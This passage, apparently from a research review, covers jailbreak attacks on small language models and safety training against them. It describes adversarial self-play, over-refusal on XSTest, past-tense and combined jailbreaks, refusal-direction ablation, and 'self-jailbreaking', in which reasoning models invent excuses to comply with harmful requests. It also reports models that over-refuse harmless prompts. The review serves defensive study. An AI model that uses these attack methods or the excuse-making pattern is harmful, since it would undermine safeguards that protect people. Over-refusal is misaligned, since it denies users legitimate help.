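The mean of the ten scores fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The attack styles were held out of training, but the harmful topics were less strictly separated. The training requests came from BeaverTails too, though from a different part of it, and the description of the attacker's training data also lists JailbreakBench.

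By a rough calculation, refusals account for about two-thirds of the reduction in the mean score across the whole table, and weaker answers account for the rest. If the refusal rates had changed as they did but the answers that got through had kept their original quality, the mean score would have fallen to about 0.34. On JailbreakBench, the defender refused 11% of PAIR attacks both before and after training, so its score improved only because its harmful answers became less specific or convincing. Answers may have weakened because the model had become more cautious, or because it had become worse at answering in general.

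PAIR probably held up best because it uses each refusal to revise the request, whereas the defender had trained on finished, single-message rewrites. The same defender blocked every PAIR prompt that researchers had prepared beforehand. Under translation, the refusal rate on JailbreakBench dropped from 92% to 77%. The score is still low, but the drop is worrying, and Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute it to training that slightly weakened refusal in other languages.

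In each of two more rounds, the attacker trained against the improved defender and the defender trained on the new attacks. The mean fell to 0.162 after the first of these rounds and 0.115 after the second. PAIR remained the most effective attack, with scores of 0.218 and 0.278 on the two datasets. The translation scores hardly changed.

### Swapping the training attacks

For the comparison run, the researchers replaced the attacker's rewrites with PAIR attacks but kept the same starting model, two training stages and settings. The mean score fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the original defender.

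Those averages understate the difference because they include PAIR, which the second model had trained on. On the other four families, which neither model had trained on, the mean fell by 51% for the original defender and by 9% for the second model. The second model's score under PAP changed little, from 0.472 to 0.477 on one dataset and from 0.646 to 0.593 on the other. Its reduction against PAIR was 79%, compared with 24% for the original defender. Both models became worse at resisting translation on JailbreakBench, so the shared training procedure is a more likely cause there than the choice of attacks.

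This is good evidence that the training attacks largely determine what carries over, but weaker evidence about which property of the attacks matters. Markasserithodi and colleagues think that an attacker exploring without templates finds basic framings that recur in many named attacks. They ran the comparison to rule out the simpler explanation that any varied collection of attacks would work as well. But PAIR is a single family of attacks, so the comparison data lacked both variety and free exploration. Separating the effects of these two properties would require training a third defender on an equally large mixture of many human-designed attack styles.

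### Attackers that adapt during training

CHASE trained its attacker and defender in turns, keeping one fixed while the other trained. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a single model for both roles throughout. In each game, the model rewrote a request as the attacker and then answered it as the defender, with private reasoning in each role. A classifier called WildGuard labelled whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker gained if it got a harmful answer or got the defender to refuse a harmless request. Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless, so the defender couldn't win by refusing everything.

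Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. They prove that no prompt draws a harmful answer at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If one did, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would then do better by always refusing, so play would not be at equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "harmful" means harmful according to the reward model. A model that refuses every request would also satisfy the theorem's conclusion, so the extra rules about harmless requests are important for preventing blanket refusal.

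The most relevant comparison is with RL on fixed prompts. Both versions shown here included some SFT on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities. The figures are attack success rates.

| Model | Test attacks | Before | RL on fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
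| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Self-play was clearly better on WildJailbreak, but the starting requests came from a different section of that same dataset. It made almost no difference on a collection of role-play jailbreaks or on HarmBench, whose attacks came from 15 methods that other researchers had run on other models. Without the added SFT, self-play led on HarmBench by 3 to 6 percentage points, but those models also complied less often with harmless requests worded like attacks.

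Liu and colleagues call the fixed prompts static attacks, but their description of the data suggests that the prompts were plain requests without any disguise. If so, the experiment compares training with and without disguised requests, and training against an attacker that adapts may help less than it appears to.

Live attacks succeeded less often after self-play training. PAIR's success rate fell from 29.7% to 14.8% on the 3B model and from 30.5% to 18.5% on the 7B model. AutoDAN's fell from 51.8% to 45.2% on the 3B model and from 55.5% to 33.6% on the 7B model. Liu and colleagues list no live-attack results for RL on fixed prompts, so these figures don't show whether self-play was necessary for the improvement.

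In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train separate attacker and defender models together, with rewards based on comparing pairs of answers. They report that the defender became more helpful and harder to attack. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes a system that also trains the judge, using labels decided by majority vote.

The main evidence for very small models comes from *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026). They first removed the existing safety training from four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They then ran their method, Self-MOA, for 15 rounds. In each round, one helper model expanded harmful requests, another disguised their intent, and the target model answered. Automated judges scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. Self-MOA retrained the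 helpers on successful attacks and used a variant of DPO to train the target on pairs of answers with different scores. This is preference training on the model's own recent answers, not RL in the sense used here.

Saha and colleagues compared Self-MOA with the same preference method trained on PKU-RLHF, a fixed dataset of about 70,000 examples with human labels. Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data, and its safety scores were 17.1% better on a group of harmful-request datasets and 12.3% better on a larger benchmark that includes rewritten attacks. The harmful-request datasets consist mainly of plainly worded requests, so they test new questions more than new attacks. The result is encouraging for developers with small budgets, but the two training sets also differ in their prompts, who wrote the answers and who labelled them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attacks as the CHASE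 comparison does. Saha and colleagues also warn that the method may perform differently on a model that still has its original safety training.

### What the CHASE defender stopped answering

The CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca prompts, but the SFT stage had included helpful answers to other prompts from the same dataset. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the defender would also answer ordinary prompts from other sources.

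XSTest, which the TARS experiment also used, is a harder test, with 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 similar ones that are unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which in computing means to stop a program. The CHASE defender refused 99% of the unsafe prompts but complied with 44.4% of the safe ones. Liu and colleagues measured 92.4% compliance on the safe prompts for the Llama model that CHASE started from, though with a different scoring system.

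The defender answered 96% of the questions about public figures and 76% of those asking for definitions. It answered only 24% of the prompts with figurative language, 16% of those about the private details of fictional characters, and 8% of those set in games or other safe contexts. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that these refusals are an acceptable tradeoff, since most jailbreaks that people share online involve some kind of pretence.

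That justification doesn't cover refusals of harmless requests that involve no pretence, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. Even with the extra caution, hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The model seems to have learned to treat fiction as suspicious without reliably learning to recognise harm within it.

General ability also fell. The score on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks graded out of 10, dropped from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in mathematics, science and the humanities. The researchers had expected to avoid this by using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, but the added parameters affect the answer to every prompt, harmful or not. A drop of this size makes it more likely that some of the "weaker answers" in the attack tests reflect a less capable model. These losses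 were measured only after the first round, so it is unknown how much usefulness the model lost as its attack scores fell in later rounds.

### How harmless prompts prevent blanket refusal

CHASE's GRPO stage contained no harmless prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues left them out because the model already answered such prompts well, so it would have learned almost nothing from them. That is true at the start of training, but if the model later begins to refuse harmless requests, its groups of answers to them will contain both refusals and helpful answers, and GRPO can use the difference to correct it. Without those prompts, the reward does not discourage such refusals.

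Kim and colleagues saw the drift in their early TARS runs, which used only harmful prompts and rewarded any answer that was not harmful. A refusal, an irrelevant remark or a blank response could therefore earn the full reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. It also stopped reasoning properly, presumably because it could give a standard refusal without reasoning.

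This is why the final TARS mixtures included two kinds of harmless prompt. Ordinary requests made the model's reasoning longer again, and requests that only sounded harmful reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe. Ordinary requests alone work less well, because a model can learn to answer or refuse based only on how harmful a prompt sounds.

As another remedy, Kim and colleagues scored the answers to harmful prompts with a general reward model that also rewards helpfulness. The balance between safety and compliance was similar, but changing the mixture of prompts gave them a wider range of balances to choose from.

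### Why a block rate needs a second number

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only attacks. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of a 27-billion-parameter model, therefore uses XSTest as well as a benchmark of harmful requests. Its fine-tuned model refused 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, so blanket refusal can't explain how rarely it complied with harmful ones.

One way to combine the two rates comes from signal detection theory, which studies how well people or instruments tell a signal from noise. The measure is called d′ ("d-prime"):

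d′ = z(share of attacks refused) − z(share of safe prompts refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 95% gives 1.64 and 5% gives −1.64. A model that refuses attacks and safe prompts equally often has a d′ of 0, however high its block rate.

Suppose that model A refuses 95% of attacks and 5% of safe prompts, while model B refuses 97% of attacks and 56% of safe prompts. B has a slightly higher block rate, but A is much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. A's d′ is 1.64 + 1.64, or about 3.3, and B's is 1.88 − 0.15, or about 1.7. If A's developers made it more cautious until it also refused 97% of attacks, it would refuse about 8% of safe prompts according to the formula, compared with B's 56%.

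The same calculation gives the CHASE defender a d′ of about 2.2 on XSTest. Liu and colleagues' figures imply about 2.8 for the original Llama model and 3.2 after self-play. The two studies scored the answers differently, so small differences in d′ mean little, but CHASE's training mostly made the model more likely to refuse and does not appear to have improved its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones on this test.

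The measure assumes that harmful and safe prompts form two bell curves of equal width along a scale of apparent danger, which is at best an approximation. It also depends on the choice of safe prompts. In one version of Liu and colleagues' self-play, without the private reasoning, Llama complied with 98.5% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are worded like jailbreaks. Testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed this problem. The best safe prompts for this kind of test are harmless requests in the same styles as the attacks, since a model that has learned to refuse a style will refuse those too.

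Other defences can make models refuse safe prompts too. Liu and colleagues also tried latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. It removed nearly all harmful answers from Llama, but compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### Safe completions

All of these methods rely mainly on refusal for safety. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe an alternative that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to give as much help as it safely can, which may mean a full answer, a general overview without dangerous details, or a refusal that suggests something else.

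For prompts related to safety, the RL reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose that a user asks about a subject with both legitimate and dangerous uses. A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A curt refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2, while a safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The overview wins. The rule also lets GRPO-style training learn from a group in which every answer is safe.

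Refusal training focuses on the intent behind a prompt, which a user can hide. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, refused a suspicious-sounding request but fully answered a technical version that asked for the same information. In principle, a reward based on the content of the answer should be harder to evade by rewording the prompt.

Researchers compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. OpenAI has not disclosed o4-mini's size, but it is probably much larger than the small models discussed here. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer. It kept safety about the same on openly malicious requests, with a small decline on those about illicit activities. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion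 model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and considered a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

These tests did not include PAIR, AutoDAN or the other attacks in the CHASE experiment, so they don't show how well safe completions resist a determined attacker. The method may also be hard to transfer to small models. To give a safe overview, a model must distinguish dangerous details from harmless ones, and Yuan and colleagues found the approach especially well suited to stronger models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to give partial help could easily include dangerous details.

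## Where does learned refusal stop, and why?

Even after training on disguised requests, the CHASE defender remained weak against PAIR and became slightly worse at refusing translated requests. Released chat models have similar gaps, some of which appear after very small changes to a request. The cause of these gaps affects whether more RL of the same kind would help.

### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed 20 tries per request, each with a new rewording, and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Three judges labelled the answers. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for the direct requests, then for the past-tense versions.

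| Model | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3 70B as judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% → 27% | 0% → 9% | 7% → 32% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% → 82% | 5% → 41% | 13% → 70% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% → 74% | 0% → 51% | 3% → 68% |

Llama-3 8B resisted the attack best of the eight models in the main test. It was also the only one the researchers tested with an added safety prompt, so its training may explain only part of its resistance. The attack worked by every judge's ratings, but its success rate against Llama-3 8B was three times as high with GPT-4 as the judge as with Llama-3 70B. The Llama judge's instructions required specific harmful details, which a general answer about history may lack.

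Rewording the requests in the future tense worked less well, with success rates of 11% on Llama-3 8B and 59% on Gemma-2 9B, as judged by GPT-4. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. Treating them that way is partly reasonable, since people have good reasons to ask how crimes happened, but it becomes a safety failure when the answer contains instructions that still work.

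To test whether extra training would close the gap, they then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal. They mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the model on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success (GPT-4 as judge) | Over-refusal |
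|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The extra examples closed the gap but considerably increased over-refusal. The 2% mixture looks like the best compromise, since it prevented about two-thirds of the successful attacks and added only three points of over-refusal. The test requests were new but had the same style as the training examples, so the result doesn't show whether the model also became better at refusing other disguises.

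The weakness has persisted in later large models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 requests set in Nigeria, in English and Hausa. The models gave unsafe answers to 84.4% of the past-tense versions, 60.0% of the present-tense ones and 42.8% of the future-tense ones. The high present-tense figure suggests that the models would often answer many of the requests, some of which concerned cheating in exams, even without the past tense. The 24-point difference between past and present tense is therefore a better measure of the past tense's effect than the 84.4% figure.

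*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used the same attack as a baseline on 11 large models. It succeeded on 57% of requests on average, with rates of 45% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. The judge counted an answer as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so these figures may overstate how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

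Neither retest included a small model. But Wang and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B guided reasoning without using any past-tense examples, and this made the past-tense attack much less effective. Adding such examples is therefore not the only way to narrow the gap.

### Combining techniques

Learned refusal can also fail when an attacker combines several techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with a combination. The model has about 20 billion parameters, which is above this report's size limit for small models.

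Those percentages are less precise than they look, because they count the categories of harm in which the attack succeeded, and there were only seven. The researchers wrote 70 prompts, ten for each category, but the comparison is between 1 category for the single technique and 5 for the combination. If single and combined techniques were equally effective, a gap at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which treats the categories as independent. The comparison also includes only one of the three techniques on its own, so it doesn't show that the model resisted each of them singly. One pair of techniques succeeded in as many categories as all three together, while the other two pairs succeeded in 2 and 3.

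An older experiment gives stronger evidence that combining attacks is dangerous. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, put 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and labelled the answers by hand. Three simple techniques succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of the requests when used separately, and on 56% when combined. A larger combination succeeded on 94%. If safety training has to cover combinations as well as individual techniques, the number of cases grows very quickly, since ten techniques make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

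A test of a released model can't show the limits of RL, although Shida and colleagues present their result as evidence of them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with human feedback, a method for ranking developers' instructions above users', and a method that teaches the model to reason about safety before it answers. The failure could come from any of these, from how they interact, or from something that none of them changed, and the study didn't compare the model with a copy from before the RL stage. The past-tense results have the same limitation, since most models in that study were trained with both SFT and RL from human feedback.

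### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and researchers still use both. The first is competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Some attackers tell the model to begin its answer in an agreeable way, and others forbid the usual wording of a refusal. Both instructions seem to be harmless requests about style, but following them makes it harder for the model to refuse.

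The researchers tested this by altering the instructions that were supposed to create the conflict. Asking GPT-4 for an agreeable opening worked on 22% of the requests, while asking for a neutral greeting worked on 6%. Forbidding refusal wording worked on 25%, and reversing that instruction worked on none. The differences are only five and eight requests out of 32, but both are in the predicted direction.

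RL doesn't remove the conflict. Wei and colleagues point out that the usual objective for RL from human feedback penalizes moving too far from the original model, so even safety training must balance safety against staying close to that model's behavior. GRPO typically includes a similar penalty.

The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model can follow some kinds of input that it never learned to refuse. GPT-4, for example, could read requests in a common text encoding and answered 34% of them. The past-tense experiment also supports this explanation, because supplying the missing kind of example fixed the problem.

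Anthropic's Claude v1.3 shows how narrow a range of attacks learned refusal can cover. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The model refused even a harmless request in the same role-play format, so, like the CHASE defender, it seems to have learned to distrust a format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their 28 attacks worked.

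Mismatched generalisation can become a circular explanation. Any failure on a new style shows that refusal did not extend to that style, so the label adds little unless someone shows that the model understood the request. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) measured understanding separately in ten models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. He used 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, plus versions with the Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters and some English letters replaced with digits.

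Refusal fell sharply. Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% of the Arabic requests and about 12% of the same requests in Latin letters. But the models rarely gave harmful help instead. These are the average results for the ten models on the Arabic requests:

| Response | Arabic script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 93.2% | 25.4% |
| On topic, without refusing | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% |
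| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% |

A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in 1% of all responses in the study, and in at most 4.5% of any model's responses on any rewritten script. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would therefore have greatly exaggerated the danger.

Bin Safi tested whether the models failed to refuse because they couldn't read the text. Each model had to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options. The test used the model's probabilities for the four answer letters, so the model had no chance to refuse. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning 78.5% of the time for Arabic in Latin letters, compared with 25% for guessing, yet it refused only 5% of those requests.

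Both accounts have trouble explaining why the model could work out the meaning when asked to, but usually didn't act on it when it answered, either by refusing or by helping. Telling models to decode the request first and then respond to their own decoding raised refusal in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script, closing up to 79% of the gap without retraining. For small models in particular, some apparent limits of refusal may be limits on how much the model works out before it starts to answer.

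### Does RL only shift probability?

Shida and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why learned refusal is unlikely to protect against unfamiliar attacks. They cite research on reasoning which suggests that RL makes a model use its existing abilities more often but doesn't give it new ones. If safety training works the same way, they argue, it makes familiar refusals more likely but leaves the model able to write harmful answers.

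A model that has learned to refuse usually still has the knowledge it would need to comply, which is why jailbreaks obtain useful answers at all. Refusal can still be broad, because shifting probability on the training prompts can change the answers to other prompts too. Almost any chat model can already write a refusal, so training only needs to widen the range of prompts that trigger one. Microsoft found in 15 language models that further RL can also remove refusal across topics absent from the training. SFT shifts probability as well, so the argument that refusal must be narrow because RL shifts probability would apply equally to SFT.

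Even if training raises the odds of refusal by the same factor on every prompt, familiar or not, some attacks can still succeed. Suppose the factor is 100. If the model used to refuse a request 10% of the time, the odds of refusal rise from 1 to 9 to 100 to 9, and it now refuses about 92% of the time. If it used to refuse a disguised version of the request once in 10,000 tries, it now refuses about 1% of the time, so the attack still works about 99% of the time.

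Real training won't be this uniform, but the example shows why we can't tell from a high attack success rate after RL whether training had no effect on refusals of a new attack style or increased them too little. To find out, researchers would have to estimate the probability of refusal before and after RL, which takes many answers per prompt when refusals are rare.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases.

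They then tested the original versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training. When they supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the words. These models could already finish a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making them start one.

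Training seems to have mainly changed how the models begin their answers. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its original version by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. On harmful answers, the two versions differed much more in the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

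RL does little to teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, because it scores only answers that the model writes itself. Once the model begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why the same pattern appears in SFT and DPO. In SFT, training pushes up a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For an unexpected first word with p = 0.05, 1 − p is 0.95, compared with only 0.01 for a predictable later word with p = 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, its remaining words are fairly predictable, so most of the learning happens at the start.

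Their proof assumes that the later words are almost certain. In their measurements of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities of these words levelled off at around 0.5, so the later words still receive a substantial gradient. The proof doesn't cover GRPO, but GRPO also adjusts the log-probability of each token, so the same factor of 1 − p applies.

The first-token account explains why attacks that force or coax a model into an agreeable opening, as GCG is designed to do, are so effective. It explains the past-tense attack less well, because there nobody supplies an opening and the model itself fails to begin a refusal. Shallow training may explain why the model doesn't stop once it has begun to answer, but not why putting the request in the past tense leads it to begin.

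Training can also extend refusal beyond the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, and it often resisted these exploits better. Lyu and colleagues found that even a long refusal can turn harmful if someone inserts a short harmful passage partway through, so the model has to learn to recover at any point in its answer.

Methods that make a model reason before it answers may more naturally extend the effect of safety training beyond the start of a response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason using rewards a program can check. The trained model differed from the original throughout its reasoning and answer on safety prompts, but differed little on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports a change spread over a stage in which the model assesses the conversation before deciding how to respond. These results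 show that shallow safety training isn't inevitable. But KL divergence from the original model also rises when the trained model merely writes in a different style, so attacks are still a better test of depth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence for shallow training comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

### A single direction for refusal

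Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, then took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

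The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. When the researchers erased this direction from the model's activations, the model stopped refusing most harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list yoga's health benefits on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen and Yi developers had taught refusal by fine-tuning, while the Gemma and Llama developers had used preference-based methods. This similarity does not suggest that preference-based training produces a fundamentally different kind of refusal. But it is weak evidence about RL itself, because the two groups also differ in their original models and training data.

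The direction also carries over to a different model design. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) mapped it from Llama-3.1-8B into Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses a different mechanism to pass information along a text. Removing the mapped direction weakened refusal in that model too.

This suggests that a disguised request may succeed by failing to activate the refusal direction strongly enough. Arditi and colleagues found that GCG-type strings suppress this direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. Training such a model to recognise more kinds of harm wouldn't help much against those attacks, because it already recognises the harm but doesn't refuse.

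A single direction is also too simple an account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the other categories.

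Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. If RL mostly strengthens this shared control, it will make a model more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The CHASE defender's results on XSTest fit that pattern, although nobody has examined its activations to check.

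Bin Safi's results with rewritten requests show that some refusals of unusual text depend on something other than the direction that controls refusal of ordinary text. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction found with ordinary English eliminated only 29% of the refusals when digits replaced some letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, a similar removal eliminated at most 2%. However, removing the direction found with Arabic text from Gemma-2-9B eliminated every refusal of Arabic requests written in Latin letters.

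### Reasoning past a refusal

All the gaps so far involve an attacker who changes the request. The failure that Ren and colleagues saw after mathematical training occurs without an attacker. Yong and Bach (2026) studied it in detail in *Self-Jailbreaking*, including after training on programming. In its reasoning, a model might classify a request to steal credit card details as criminal, then assume that the user is a security professional and provide a plan.

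The researchers tested models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if a judge rated it at least 2 on a five-point scale of harm. This is a low threshold, but they used it for both groups. Excuses of this kind appeared in 20% to 60% of the cases where a reasoning model gave a harmful answer, so they explain only part of the decline.

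The pattern appeared after SFT, after RL and after both. Yong and Bach list two of the model families as trained with RL alone. One of these, Nvidia's 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model, started from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so its failure can't be attributed to RL alone.

The models could still identify harmful requests. When the researchers asked three of them to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning described the request as harmful or illegal.

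To test whether the excuses caused the compliance, Yong and Bach paused one 7-billion-parameter model at each excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They then compared how each version changed the model's activations. The excuses lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9 and raised a measure of compliance by 3.1, while the replacement sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. When they artificially raised perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model refused more often.

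Reasoning improved safety in TARS but can damage it elsewhere, partly because the rewards differ. The TARS reward penalised a harmful answer however the model had reached it, so reasoning that led to compliance earned less. A reward for correct mathematics has no such penalty, and it can make the model better at finding a way to complete a task, including one it should refuse.

Yong and Bach repaired the 7-billion-parameter model by retraining it with SFT, adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to its 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle examples. It then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse, so the added examples seem to have made the model less likely to comply after generating an excuse, without stopping it from generating them.

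## Does it matter that the model is small?

Many failures of learned refusal, such as the past-tense attack and self-jailbreaking, also occur in much larger models. Size could still matter in three ways. Small models might be less safe at release, gain less from the same safety training, or gain just as much against familiar attacks but less against new ones. The last would be the most worrying, because a developer can train an unsafe model further but can't train it on attacks that nobody has thought of.

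### Small models as developers release them

Many small models are unsafe on release, but below about 7 billion parameters their training seems to matter more than their size. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 63 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, first plainly and then using seven attacks: GCG, four other attacks that search for a string of tokens, PAP, and human-written jailbreak templates. A HarmBench classifier judged the answers.

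Of the 63 models, 30 had an average attack success rate above 40%, and 24 gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions asked without a jailbreak. The averages for five families show no consistent effect of size.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2B: 35.2% | 7B: 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 36.1% | 7B: 38.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B: 19.9% | 3B: 31.4% |
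| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B: 26.7% | 7B: 40.6% |
| SmolLM | 135M: 39.8% | 1.7B: 67.1% |

The researchers suggest that larger models follow instructions better, including those in a jailbreak. A tiny model can also fail to understand the attack. MobiLlama-0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of the plain questions but to only 2% of the questions wrapped in hand-written templates, probably because the long templates distracted it from the question.

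Training made a large difference between models of the same size. Attacks on MiniCPM-2B had an average success rate of 28.7% against the version trained with SFT and 53.8% against the version trained with DPO. The effect of DPO depends on which answers the training pairs treat as better, and developers often use it to improve chat in general, so this result doesn't mean that DPO is bad for safety.

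The survey has no models above 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether small models are less safe than large ones. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, covers a much wider range. Pal gave 12 models 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. These are the attack success rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | In jailbreak templates |
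|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% |

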